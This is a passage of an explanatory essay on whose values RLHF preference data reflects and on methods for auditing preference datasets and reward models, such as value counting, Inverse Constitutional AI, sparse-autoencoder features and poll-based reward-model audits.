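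Another remedy is to recruit people with different outlooks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that individual evaluators needn't be balanced, because people with contrasting views can expose each other's blind spots. This should help where contemporaries disagree, but it can't expose assumptions that nearly everyone shares at the time, which tend to be the ones that surprise later generations.

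### What alignment researchers say about values

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 to find out what researchers mean by values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. At least two team members coded each paper. The table shows four of their findings, each with the coders' rate of agreement on the matching question.

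| Finding | Share of papers | Coders' agreement | Kappa (0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues put average agreement between coders at around 85%, but the 15 questions in their reliability table average about 70%. In a rough worst case, where every paper the coders disagreed about was wrongly counted towards the finding, about 54% of papers would still leave values undefined, 67% would still use preferences in their place, and 71% would still name no group. So "most papers" is probably right in all three cases, even if the exact percentages aren't. The figure for static values would fall to about 4%, so we can't conclude from the study whether most researchers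 think values change.

The study's figures on annotators contradict each other. It reports that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, but that 77% of the papers using human raters did not. If 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The coders also agreed only 64% of the time on whether a paper gave this number, with a kappa of 0.06. Many papers probably leave the number out, but the study doesn't reliably establish what share.

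The choice of papers also made some results likely. Three of the four starting papers are about RLHF or its forerunner, so we would expect papers that cite them to use preferences. A paper that names no group may not assume that everyone shares the same values. Leike and colleagues, whom Smart and colleagues quote, wrote in 2018 that their method was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided it received enough feedback. One can read this as leaving the choice of values to whoever uses the method. But somebody has to supply the feedback, and if no one chooses the values deliberately, the choice falls to whichever annotators the company happens to hire.

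### The argument stated exactly

The historicist critique of preference data comes to this:

1. A label records which answer a particular person chose, at a particular time, under a particular employer's rules.
2. What people choose, and what they mean by words such as "helpful", depends partly on such circumstances.
3. The labels are therefore direct evidence only of how those people judged in those circumstances.
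4. To call the labels "human values", we need a further premise: that the choices expressed what the annotators valued, and that people in other places and times value the same things.

This argument doesn't require strong historicism. Hume would also have needed the further premise, though he would have expected it to hold more often. The argument also doesn't make the data useless, since almost anyone would choose a clear answer over a garbled one. But we have much less reason to expect people to agree on the better answer when a user asks whether to take a job abroad against his parents' wishes.

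Every study goes beyond its sample. Doctors test a drug on a few thousand people in a particular year and then prescribe it to people outside the trial. But they have independent reasons to think that most people's kidneys work in much the same way, and they look for exceptions. For values, history gives us reasons to expect exceptions on subjects such as family, religion and authority, and fewer on others.

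Developers can test part of the premise by collecting the same judgements in other countries, under other employers and without guidelines, and by repeating the exercise every few years. They cannot yet collect judgements from people in 2060. OpenAI took only a small step in this direction when it ran a test with other annotators from the same hired team. Its data supports a narrower claim about what roughly 40 contractors chose under OpenAI's guidelines.

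### Could a model fix the outlook of one period?

Suppose a company had built a chatbot in 1955 and asked American annotators to compare two answers to a mother of young children who wanted a job. Many would probably have chosen the answer that told her to stay at home. Attitudes changed over the next decades, but a reward model trained on those choices would not have changed with them. Arzberger and colleagues call this risk "value locking".

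The outlook in old preference data could outlast the first model trained on it. Lambert and colleagues note that a company may reuse a private reward model to train its next system. A model can also produce labels used to train other models, and its text can end up in the training data of later base models. People who have consulted chatbots for years may absorb some of their attitudes and bring them to annotation work. New labels would then seem to confirm the old ones, even though the earlier model had partly caused the agreement.

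Nobody has shown that training AI on preference data is freezing society's values on a large scale. But companies often replace their models, collect new data and can quickly rewrite their guidelines, so the values a chatbot expresses might well change faster than those of the society using it. In that case, the bigger worry is that a few companies will decide when values change.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, suggest that this problem may be smaller for base models. They regard values such as fairness as social objects with long and contested histories. A child learns the idea of fairness from the norms around her, then changes it slightly through her own words and actions. A base model learns from text that reflects many such uses, so Pock and colleagues argue that it already grasps human values "in concept", and that on some ethical views the usual alignment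 methods could be counterproductive.

A base model draws on text from far more periods than a set of labels collected in one year. But it learns how slaveholders used the word "fair" as well as how their opponents used it, and it can continue either group's pamphlets equally readily. Developers still need a way to select among these uses, and much of that selection is currently based on preference data.

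Some researchers have begun to study changing values directly. ProgressGym, a 2024 project by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, provides language models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Researchers can use them to test whether an alignment method keeps up as values change, or even predicts the next change. The historical models are versions of Llama 3 trained further on older texts, so modern attitudes may survive in them. Other teams avoid this by training models from scratch only on text written before a cutoff such as 1913. Both kinds of model learn only from writing that survived, and most people in the thirteenth century couldn't write, so the models are better suited to testing methods than to inferring what a medieval peasant would have preferred.

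### Do universalist proposals escape the critique?

A universalist could try to supply the missing premise by starting from a few basic values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory Smart and colleagues found in some alignment research, holds that people in all cultures share a fixed set of basic values and rank them to settle conflicts. This set would give developers a common vocabulary for describing what annotators reward. But an annotator who chooses a comforting answer over a frank one may rank comfort and frankness differently from other people.

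Evolutionary accounts face the same difficulty. If natural selection gave everyone the same moral dispositions, any group of annotators would have them. But the shared values found in the survey of 60 societies are too broad to decide most comparisons. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that evolution favoured short-term survival and loyalty to the tribe, which may serve large modern societies badly. Even a universal value could therefore be a poor one to teach an AI.

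Human rights are a more promising basis because they don't depend on a claim about human nature. Governments can agree to ban torture for religious, secular or purely practical reasons, much as the philosopher John Rawls thought that people with different outlooks could reach an "overlapping consensus". Arzberger and colleagues mention the criticism that human rights are a Western idea, which is a reason to ask who took part in the agreement but not in itself a reason to reject it. The argument about labels doesn't apply to the rights themselves, since nobody infers them from annotators' choices. But rights still need interpreting, for instance when free expression conflicts with protection from discrimination, and the argument applies again if annotators do the interpreting.

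Kazeev and Phan want developers to stop using existing preferences as the main target. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and argue that an AI should not reproduce such views just because they are common. They also argue that people say they want accurate and honest answers but often reward agreeable ones. They therefore propose training AI to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this "floor", the AI could adapt to local customs and to real trade-offs, such as between a career and family duties.

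They consider the objection that the floor is itself a product of the Western Enlightenment. They grant that any defence of it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

This reply works well for accuracy. If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine, it doesn't matter what annotators in any century would have preferred. The reply also works fairly well for honesty, if researchers can measure what a model's internal probabilities imply. But competence depends on a goal, and Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals to the user or to legitimate disagreement, which again raises the question of whose values count.

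Lawfulness is the weakest part. In 1850 the United States passed a law that required citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and applying it more predictably would not have made it better. Kazeev and Phan say they are defending predictable rules rather than every statute, and treat unjust laws as a separate problem. But a developer needs moral judgement to tell which laws are unjust, and no external benchmark provides that judgement.

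Their example of physical punishment shows how much the floor leaves open. They note that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a requirement to be lawful often wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending it. A requirement to be accurate would mean reporting the evidence that hitting harms children's development and mental health. If a parent then asked about a slap that did no lasting harm, the chatbot's answer would depend on what its developers believe children are owed.

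## How can a preference dataset be audited?

An audit systematically tests which values, or whose opinions, a dataset or model reflects. Auditors can rarely read a whole dataset. At a minute each, Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to summarise preference datasets. They can count the values that appear in the data, search for rules that would reproduce the annotators' choices, or estimate which differences between answers make annotators more likely to prefer one.

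A small invented dataset makes these methods easier to compare. It contains 20 requests for advice, each with two answers.

| Requests | How the two answers differ | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 from people nervous about an exam or interview | One is warm and long, the other brisk and short | Warm 9, brisk 3 |
| 4 more from nervous people | One is warm and short, the other brisk and long | Warm 3, brisk 1 |
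| 4 from people whose parents oppose their taking a job abroad | Both say to take the job, one in a list and the other in a paragraph of the same length | List 4, paragraph 0 |

Annotators chose the warm answer three quarters of the time, whether or not it was longer. No annotator saw an answer that took the parents' side.

### Counting values from a list

For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues first drew up a list of values. They searched nine academic journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", picked 120 articles that seemed relevant to AI, and noted the main value discussed in each. They then grouped these values into seven categories, such as Duty/Accountability and Civility/Tolerance.

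Five coders used the list to label each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the value that seemed dominant. They had first practised together and then separately labelled the same 200 items. Their agreement on those items was 0.85 out of a possible 1, which is high for judgements about values. This shows that people who have trained together can apply the categories consistently, though another team might have drawn up different categories.

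Two categories covered 68% of the items: Information Seeking (wanting information for immediate use), at 37%, and Wisdom/Knowledge (wanting to understand something more deeply), at 31%. Duty/Accountability followed with 10%, Civility/Tolerance with 8%, Empathy/Helpfulness and Well-being/Peace with 6% each, and Justice/Human and Animal Rights with 3%.

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets: Anthropic's, OpenAI's WebGPT data (which contains answers from a model that could browse the web), and a set of instructions answered by GPT-4 (Alpaca GPT-4 in the table).

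| Value | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over prosocial and civic values, and worry about models trained on them being used in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. The counts support a narrower conclusion, because they mostly describe what people asked about, and people ask for practical facts more often than they ask about justice. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts towards Information Seeking, whatever the annotator thought of the answer. Even 1.76% of Anthropic's data is about 3,000 conversations, which might or might not be enough to teach a model something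 about rights.

An audit can count a conversation towards a value that the conversation violates. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer suggested changing the definition of a woman. Obi and colleagues condemn this answer but give it as an example from the Civility/Tolerance category.

The most important result in the table is that the figures for Anthropic's chosen and rejected answers are nearly identical. If annotators had rewarded some of these values over others, we would expect the two columns to differ. There was probably a difference that the method could not detect. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are the same up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the reply the annotator was judging. For WebGPT and Alpaca GPT-4, the researchers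 classified only one answer per prompt, so those columns can't show anyone's preferences.

People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels judged 84% to be correct. The classifier did worst on empathy and well-being. It also probably undercounts justice, which it found in 1.76% of Anthropic's data, whereas the coders had found it in 3.12% of a random sample of 6,501 items. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

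In the invented dataset, coders would probably file the 16 nervous requests under empathy or well-being and the four about jobs under Information Seeking. The auditor would learn that the data is mostly about comforting people and contains nothing about justice, but she would get the same counts for chosen and rejected answers. To find out that the warmer replies were chosen, she would have to code each final reply separately and compare the chosen ones with the rejected ones.

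### Working back from choices to principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and has a model judge answers by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting with the judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. Success is measured by the share of the original choices that the model gets right.

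A model first looks at one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice. For a pair in which the warm, long answer won, it might propose "choose the warmer answer" and "choose the longer answer". Other pairs will yield near-copies, such as "choose the kinder answer", so the software groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random. The model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and marks whether it favours one answer, the other, or neither. For the invented dataset, this would give:

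| Principle | Relevant pairs | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the warmer answer | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Choose the longer answer | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Choose the list | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

By default, the researchers drop any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs or that is wrong more often than right. They rank the rest by the last column and keep the top few. A model that followed the principles about warmth and lists would reproduce 16 of the 20 choices, or 80%.

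The principle about length also passes the filter, but only because most of the warm answers were long. Length itself made no difference to these annotators. An auditor who read the list of principles without the original table could easily conclude that the annotators liked long answers.

To test the method, Findeis and colleagues built small datasets from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the principles the method produced often closely matched those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. With the original labels, adding principles made little difference because GPT-4o already agreed with the annotators, so the researchers reversed every label. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles derived from 65 of the reversed comparisons, it matched 66% of the labels in 65 others.

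The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing on the reversed labels, even with the principles that GPT-4o had written. So the share of choices reproduced depends partly on how well the auditing model can apply principles that go against its training. An auditor should also check how often the model agrees with the annotators without any principles, because reproducing 80% of choices means little if the model would have reached 80% anyway.

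Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from comparisons in PRISM and Arena, selected those that looked like potential problems, and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each principle predicted the choice when it applied, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets.

| Choose the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Arena | PRISM |
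|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Arena's voters tended to reject neutral answers, while PRISM's participants, who had been discussing values and controversies, tended to choose them. The principle about overly long answers is harder to interpret, because few people would say they want an overly long answer, though they may well want a thorough one. The model applied this principle to nearly every pair in Arena and PRISM, so it was probably just picking the longer answer, and the disapproval in the wording came from the model that wrote the principle.

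In a further test, the researchers tried to explain why PRISM participants from one region had ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually highly. They derived principles from 30 comparisons in which these participants chose Mistral's answer, and the principles favoured conciseness. But because every winning answer came from Mistral, any trait common to its answers would have seemed to explain the choices. People elsewhere who chose Mistral might also have done so for its conciseness. To show that participants from this region value conciseness more, the researchers would need to compare them with participants from other regions who saw similar pairs.

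### Finding what differs, then what wins

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the answers in the dataset differ, because annotators can only show a preference between things that differ. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer wins.

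One method finds the measurable preferences without using the labels. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the answers differ, but no single number in the result has a plain meaning.

To make the differences readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild the 1,536 numbers from only 32 features. It is called "sparse" because it uses only about four of these features for any one pair. With so few available, the network does best if each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as a list versus a paragraph. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, a negative value means the second has more, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish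 them.

To name each feature, a language model describes how the answers differ in five pairs where the feature is strong. Another model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard any feature whose values don't match the results.

The researchers then use the labels for the first time. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same. The invented dataset's 20 comparisons are far too few for a sparse autoencoder, but we can identify the features by hand as warmth and lists. Warm answers won 75% of the time both when they were longer and when they were shorter, so the regression would show an effect for warmth and none for length. The researchers report the difference between the win rates with and without a feature, which for warmth would be 75% minus 25%, or +50 percentage points.

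The invented dataset also shows why measurable preferences matter. No feature would correspond to respecting one's parents, since both answers in every pair recommended taking the job. An auditor who looked for such a feature and didn't find it would know that the data has no evidence on the question. If she looked only at which answers annotators chose, she might think they had endorsed leaving home.

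Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the larger effects. The Reddit dataset consists of human-written comments ranked by users' votes, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
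| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| PRISM | Informative answers of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Essay-like answers (+10) | Fulfilling harmful requests (−34) |
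| Tülu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal replies (−34) |

A score of −31 means that, at equal length, an answer that refused won roughly 35% of the time against an answer that didn't.

To compare five datasets directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same 12 features in each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it counted against an answer more than any other feature. Reddit users rewarded criticism and warnings about harm, which Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject.

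Developers often combine such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture gets contradictory signals about jokes or refusals. This doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators hold contradictory values, because someone who enjoys a joke in a Reddit thread may not want one from a chatbot she has asked about abortion.

PRISM and Community Alignment also differed in which preferences they could measure, although both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's model answers varied mostly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write deliberately diverse answers, which varied more in content, for example between luxury and budget travel. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that the way developers generate answers limits which values annotators can express.

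A feature's name can suggest the wrong reason for annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability scored −34, yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the requests. A user who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, for instance, was given advice about renting clothes. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, but a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

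### How much of the data do the features explain?

The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on the same data averaged 0.77. Results varied widely between datasets. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena but only 30% on Anthropic's data, so the list of features is missing most of what is predictable about the choices of Anthropic's annotators.

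The researchers also compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written. In 60% of 5,000 cases, a model judged that the reason mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The check counted any mention of the same subject, even if the annotator liked something that the feature described as missing. The result therefore suggests that the features capture things people notice, but it is weaker evidence that they explain people's choices.

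Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from their method and the top ten principles from the other on each. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles covered Arena voters' dislike of refusals. But when the researchers put both sets into one regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles remained significant and only four features did. The methods seem to find partly different things, so an auditor should use both if resources allow.

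The newer method can't show whether annotators preferred correct answers to charming ones. In the 2026 conference version, Movva and colleagues explain that they left out objective questions partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. They also removed conversations in languages other than English, which made up most of Community Alignment.

### What the auditor brings

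Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values is mainly Western, since it came from English-language journals. The examples they give for their seven categories include privacy, equity and self-care, but not loyalty to family or respect for superiors. The survey of 60 societies found approval of both in most of its records. A coder would have to file an answer that told a daughter to obey her parents under something else, perhaps courtesy. Although the coders came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, they all used the same list.

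The other two methods let a model name what it finds instead of using a fixed list. This can produce unexpected findings, such as the result about sustainability, but the model's own outlook affects the names it chooses. For example, it could describe the same answer as "avoids giving an opinion" or "respects the user's right to decide". Auditors can reduce this problem by having several models and people from different backgrounds describe the same pairs, and by reading the pairs themselves.

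Auditors also have to decide which findings count as faults. Movva and colleagues call Arena voters' dislike of refusals unsafe. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 comparisons that showed this dislike, and a reward model trained on the result did much better on a safety test. Several of their examples involve sexual material that few developers would allow. Another is a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who appears to have eaten the other passengers, which many readers would consider harmless fiction. Reversing that label replaces a voter's judgement with an auditor's. A developer may have good reasons to do this, but should record it as a decision about values rather than the correction of an error.

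Even a careful auditor can't always tell which explanation of the labels is right. If the warmer answer in every pair of the invented dataset had also been the longer one, "choose the warmer answer" and "choose the longer answer" would have fitted the labels equally well, and no regression could have distinguished them. The auditor would have to collect new pairs in which the warmer answer wasn't also the longer one. Findeis and colleagues accept that their principles may not be the ones annotators used. They also warn that failing to find a harmful principle in an audit doesn't show that the data contains none.

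An audit of a preference dataset is better evidence of what a model could learn from the data than of what the annotators valued. For example, an audit might find that choosing the longer answer would reproduce most of the labels. A reward model could learn that rule even if no annotator thought about length, so the developer has reason to act.

### From which values to whose

If a dataset doesn't record which annotator made each judgment, none of the three methods can show whose preferences it contains. In the invented dataset, the brisk answer's four wins could come from one annotator who always preferred it or from four who each chose it once, and every result above would be the same.

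Community Alignment identifies its annotators by number, which allowed Movva and colleagues to look for differences between them. Annotators differed most over whether responses used prose or lists. They strongly favored lists overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred prose. Reactions to traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varied by country, and reactions to sustainability and spiritual reflections varied with annotators' politics. The researchers report how confident we can be that these differences exist, but not how large they are.

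Annotator identifiers help only if each person made enough judgements. One check on how much annotators differed included only those with at least 200 judgements. Having several people judge the same pairs also helps, because otherwise two annotators may seem to disagree only because they saw different requests.

Better documentation would close much of the gap, but the developer has to keep the records while collecting the data. Obi and colleagues filled in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and uses. When asked who took part in collecting the data and how they were paid, they answered that the lead researcher downloaded the original datasets with a short program. They listed the original data's collection period as "Not available". Outsiders could hardly have done better, because the files contained no information about the people who judged the responses.

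For an audit to show whose values a dataset reflects, its developer would need to publish, or at least give auditors, the following records:

| Record | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| A pseudonym for the annotator on every label | Whether a split divides people or runs through each of them |
| Annotators' backgrounds, where they agree to give them, and how many labels each supplied | Which groups had most influence, and which were absent |
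| The exact question, the guidelines in force and the date | Whether a label reflects a person's own preference or the company's standard, and whether choices changed over time |
| Every answer shown, and how it was generated | What annotators had the chance to prefer |
| All individual labels, including ties, repeats and discarded ones | Whose choices disappeared through aggregation or quality checks |
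| Whether a person or a model produced the label, and any later change to it | Whether the label is a human judgement at all |

Pseudonyms don't fully protect annotators' privacy. If a dataset has only one annotator from a small country, her background may identify her, and her choices could reveal her religion or politics. Developers could publish broad categories and let approved auditors see the details under supervision.

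Anthropic's data shows how much a preference label can depend on the question workers were asked and on later changes to the data. When workers for Bai and colleagues were trying to provoke the model, they picked the more harmful answer, but the released dataset lists the less harmful one as chosen. The penalty for engaging with violent requests therefore partly reflects the workers' ability to recognise harm and Anthropic's decision about which answer to reward. An auditor who saw only the "chosen" and "rejected" columns would mistake that penalty for the workers' own preference.

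## How can a reward model be audited, and where do its values come from?

A developer may publish a reward model without records of who judged its training data. An auditor can still test the model by giving it a question with several possible answers and comparing the scores it gives each one.

### Turning scores into opinions

The usual test comes from research on language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with the public's answers. Esin Durmus and colleagues did the same with international surveys that year. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) adapted the method to reward models.

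The auditor pairs a poll question with each possible answer and has the reward model score every pair. She then converts the scores into percentages by dividing exp(score) for each answer by the sum of exp(score) over all the answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. She then measures how far these percentages are from the poll results for each group of people.

For example, one international survey asked whether people approved of the United States re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba. In the figures that Oh and colleagues reproduce, 78% of Argentinians approved and 8% disapproved; 54% of Mexicans approved and 24% disapproved. If we leave out people who didn't know or refused to answer, approval was 91% in Argentina and 69% in Mexico.

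Suppose a reward model scores "Approve" 1.1 higher than "Disapprove", which implies 75% approval. That is 6 percentage points from Mexican opinion and 16 from Argentinian opinion. Elle divides each distance by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. The model scores 0.94 for Mexico and 0.84 for Argentina, so the auditor concludes that it is closer to Mexican opinion.

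Now suppose we double all the model's scores.

| Score gap in favour of "Approve" | Implied approval | Match with Mexico | Match with Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The model now seems closer to Argentina, although it still puts the same answer first. Doubling the scores need not change the finished chatbot either, because a developer could cancel it out by doubling β, the weight of the penalty in training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) avoids comparing score gaps between models because each reward model has its own scale. An auditor who wants percentages could first rescale the scores to best predict people's choices in ordinary comparisons.

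Questions with more than two answers need a more general measure of distance. If the answers have an order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of the distribution has to move and by how many steps. On a four-point scale, moving 10% of the answers from "very good" to "very bad" counts three times as much as moving them to "somewhat good". If the answers have no order, Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats every difference between options alike.

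Another problem is that annotators judge what a chatbot should say, whereas poll respondents give their own opinions. No measure of distance can solve this. Someone who approves of relations with Cuba may still want a chatbot to stay out of the matter, so a low score for "Approve" wouldn't show that the annotators disapproved.

### What audits of this kind have found

Elle tested seven openly available reward models on PRISM and on 493 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. How well a reward model matched people overall depended more on the model than on the group of people. On PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, though differences in scale could account for some of this variation.

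The models were more consistent in how they ranked groups from best matched to worst. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and supporters of different parties (0.83), and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.30). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with strong political views tended to rank lower, as did some religious groups.

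This result is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues had found that leading language models were closest to educated liberals. One possible explanation is that the reward models give nearly equal scores to every option. Such a model would best match groups whose members are divided, and it would match committed conservatives and committed liberals badly because members of each group tend to agree with one another. An auditor could check this by repeating the comparison with a dummy model that gives every option the same score. If the same groups matched best, we could infer little about the reward models' opinions from the ranking.

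In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of scale by recording only which of two answers a model favoured. They took questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that leaned towards opposite values in the World Values Survey, then rewrite each answer in different styles, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise. The benchmark's 165,888 comparisons come from only 24 conversations, combined with 288 invented user profiles.

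Ghate and colleagues tested two trained reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. Without information about the user, all six leaned towards secular answers, such as giving God less importance or expressing less national pride. They leaned less strongly towards self-expression. The models therefore leaned away from the most common outlook among the study's roughly 94,000 survey respondents, 41% of whom combined traditional values with an emphasis on economic and physical security. Another 29% combined secular values with self-expression.

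The researchers then described a user's values and preferred style to the models and had them choose between two answers, one matching only the values and the other only the style. On average, the models chose the style match roughly two times in three, a gap of 33 percentage points. One of the trained reward models had the largest gap, at 47 points. The descriptions had contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the researchers repeated the test with four of each and found that the models still favored style.

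The answers may have differed more in style than in values, however. The styles were opposites, but an answer with the "wrong" values was sometimes only more neutral, as in some conversations about abortion. A model could have followed the style because it was the more obvious difference. Either way, anyone testing a reward model's values should keep style constant.

A reward model with an overall bias near zero may still have several biases in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and examined five of them closely, using pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The leading models tended to score the sentence that contradicted the stereotype higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and occupation. These tendencies partly cancel out when averaged.

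### Scoring every word a model knows

A poll can only reveal opinions on the questions it includes, and only among the answers it offers. Brian Christian and colleagues introduced a more open-ended search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or an emoji. Reward models built from Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built from Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

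Sorting the tokens by score shows the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. The researchers don't have to guess in advance what the model might reward, and they can't miss a high-scoring answer of that length. They also ranked words by how likely a finished language model was to produce them, but common openings such as "The" and "A" came out on top.

The search found different top-scoring words in two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

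### Values that come from the starting model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern by examining ten leading reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual goals and achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and with communion, meaning relationships with others (such as "love" and "friends").

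Researchers asked each model for the best thing in 27 slightly different ways. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 questions about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave familiar words high scores would have ranked the same words highly both times.

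The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. They are also relative, because even the models that gave agency more weight often ranked communion words near the top. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

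The models also differed on other moral dimensions. In questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed in questions about the worst thing, so the results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are harder to interpret as a difference in values.

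To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models from which developers had built the reward models. These were versions of Llama and Gemma already trained to follow instructions. The researchers measured how likely two of them were to answer with each of 82 nouns, and found the same split between agency and communion. Instruction training often uses preference data, so the split could have come from Meta's and Google's own annotators. But the researchers also found it in the earlier base models, which suggests that it began in the training on large amounts of text.

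They also compared the two families as if preference training had turned a Gemma model into a Llama model. Rafailov and colleagues' formula gives each word an implied score, based on the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities in the two models. Very rare words can distort this comparison. If one model gives a piece of junk text a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. The junk then scores about 0.000003, while a word with a 40% chance in one model and 10% in the other scores 0.35.

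By this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma one. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested, and the gap generally grew with the models' size.

### How much can preference data change?

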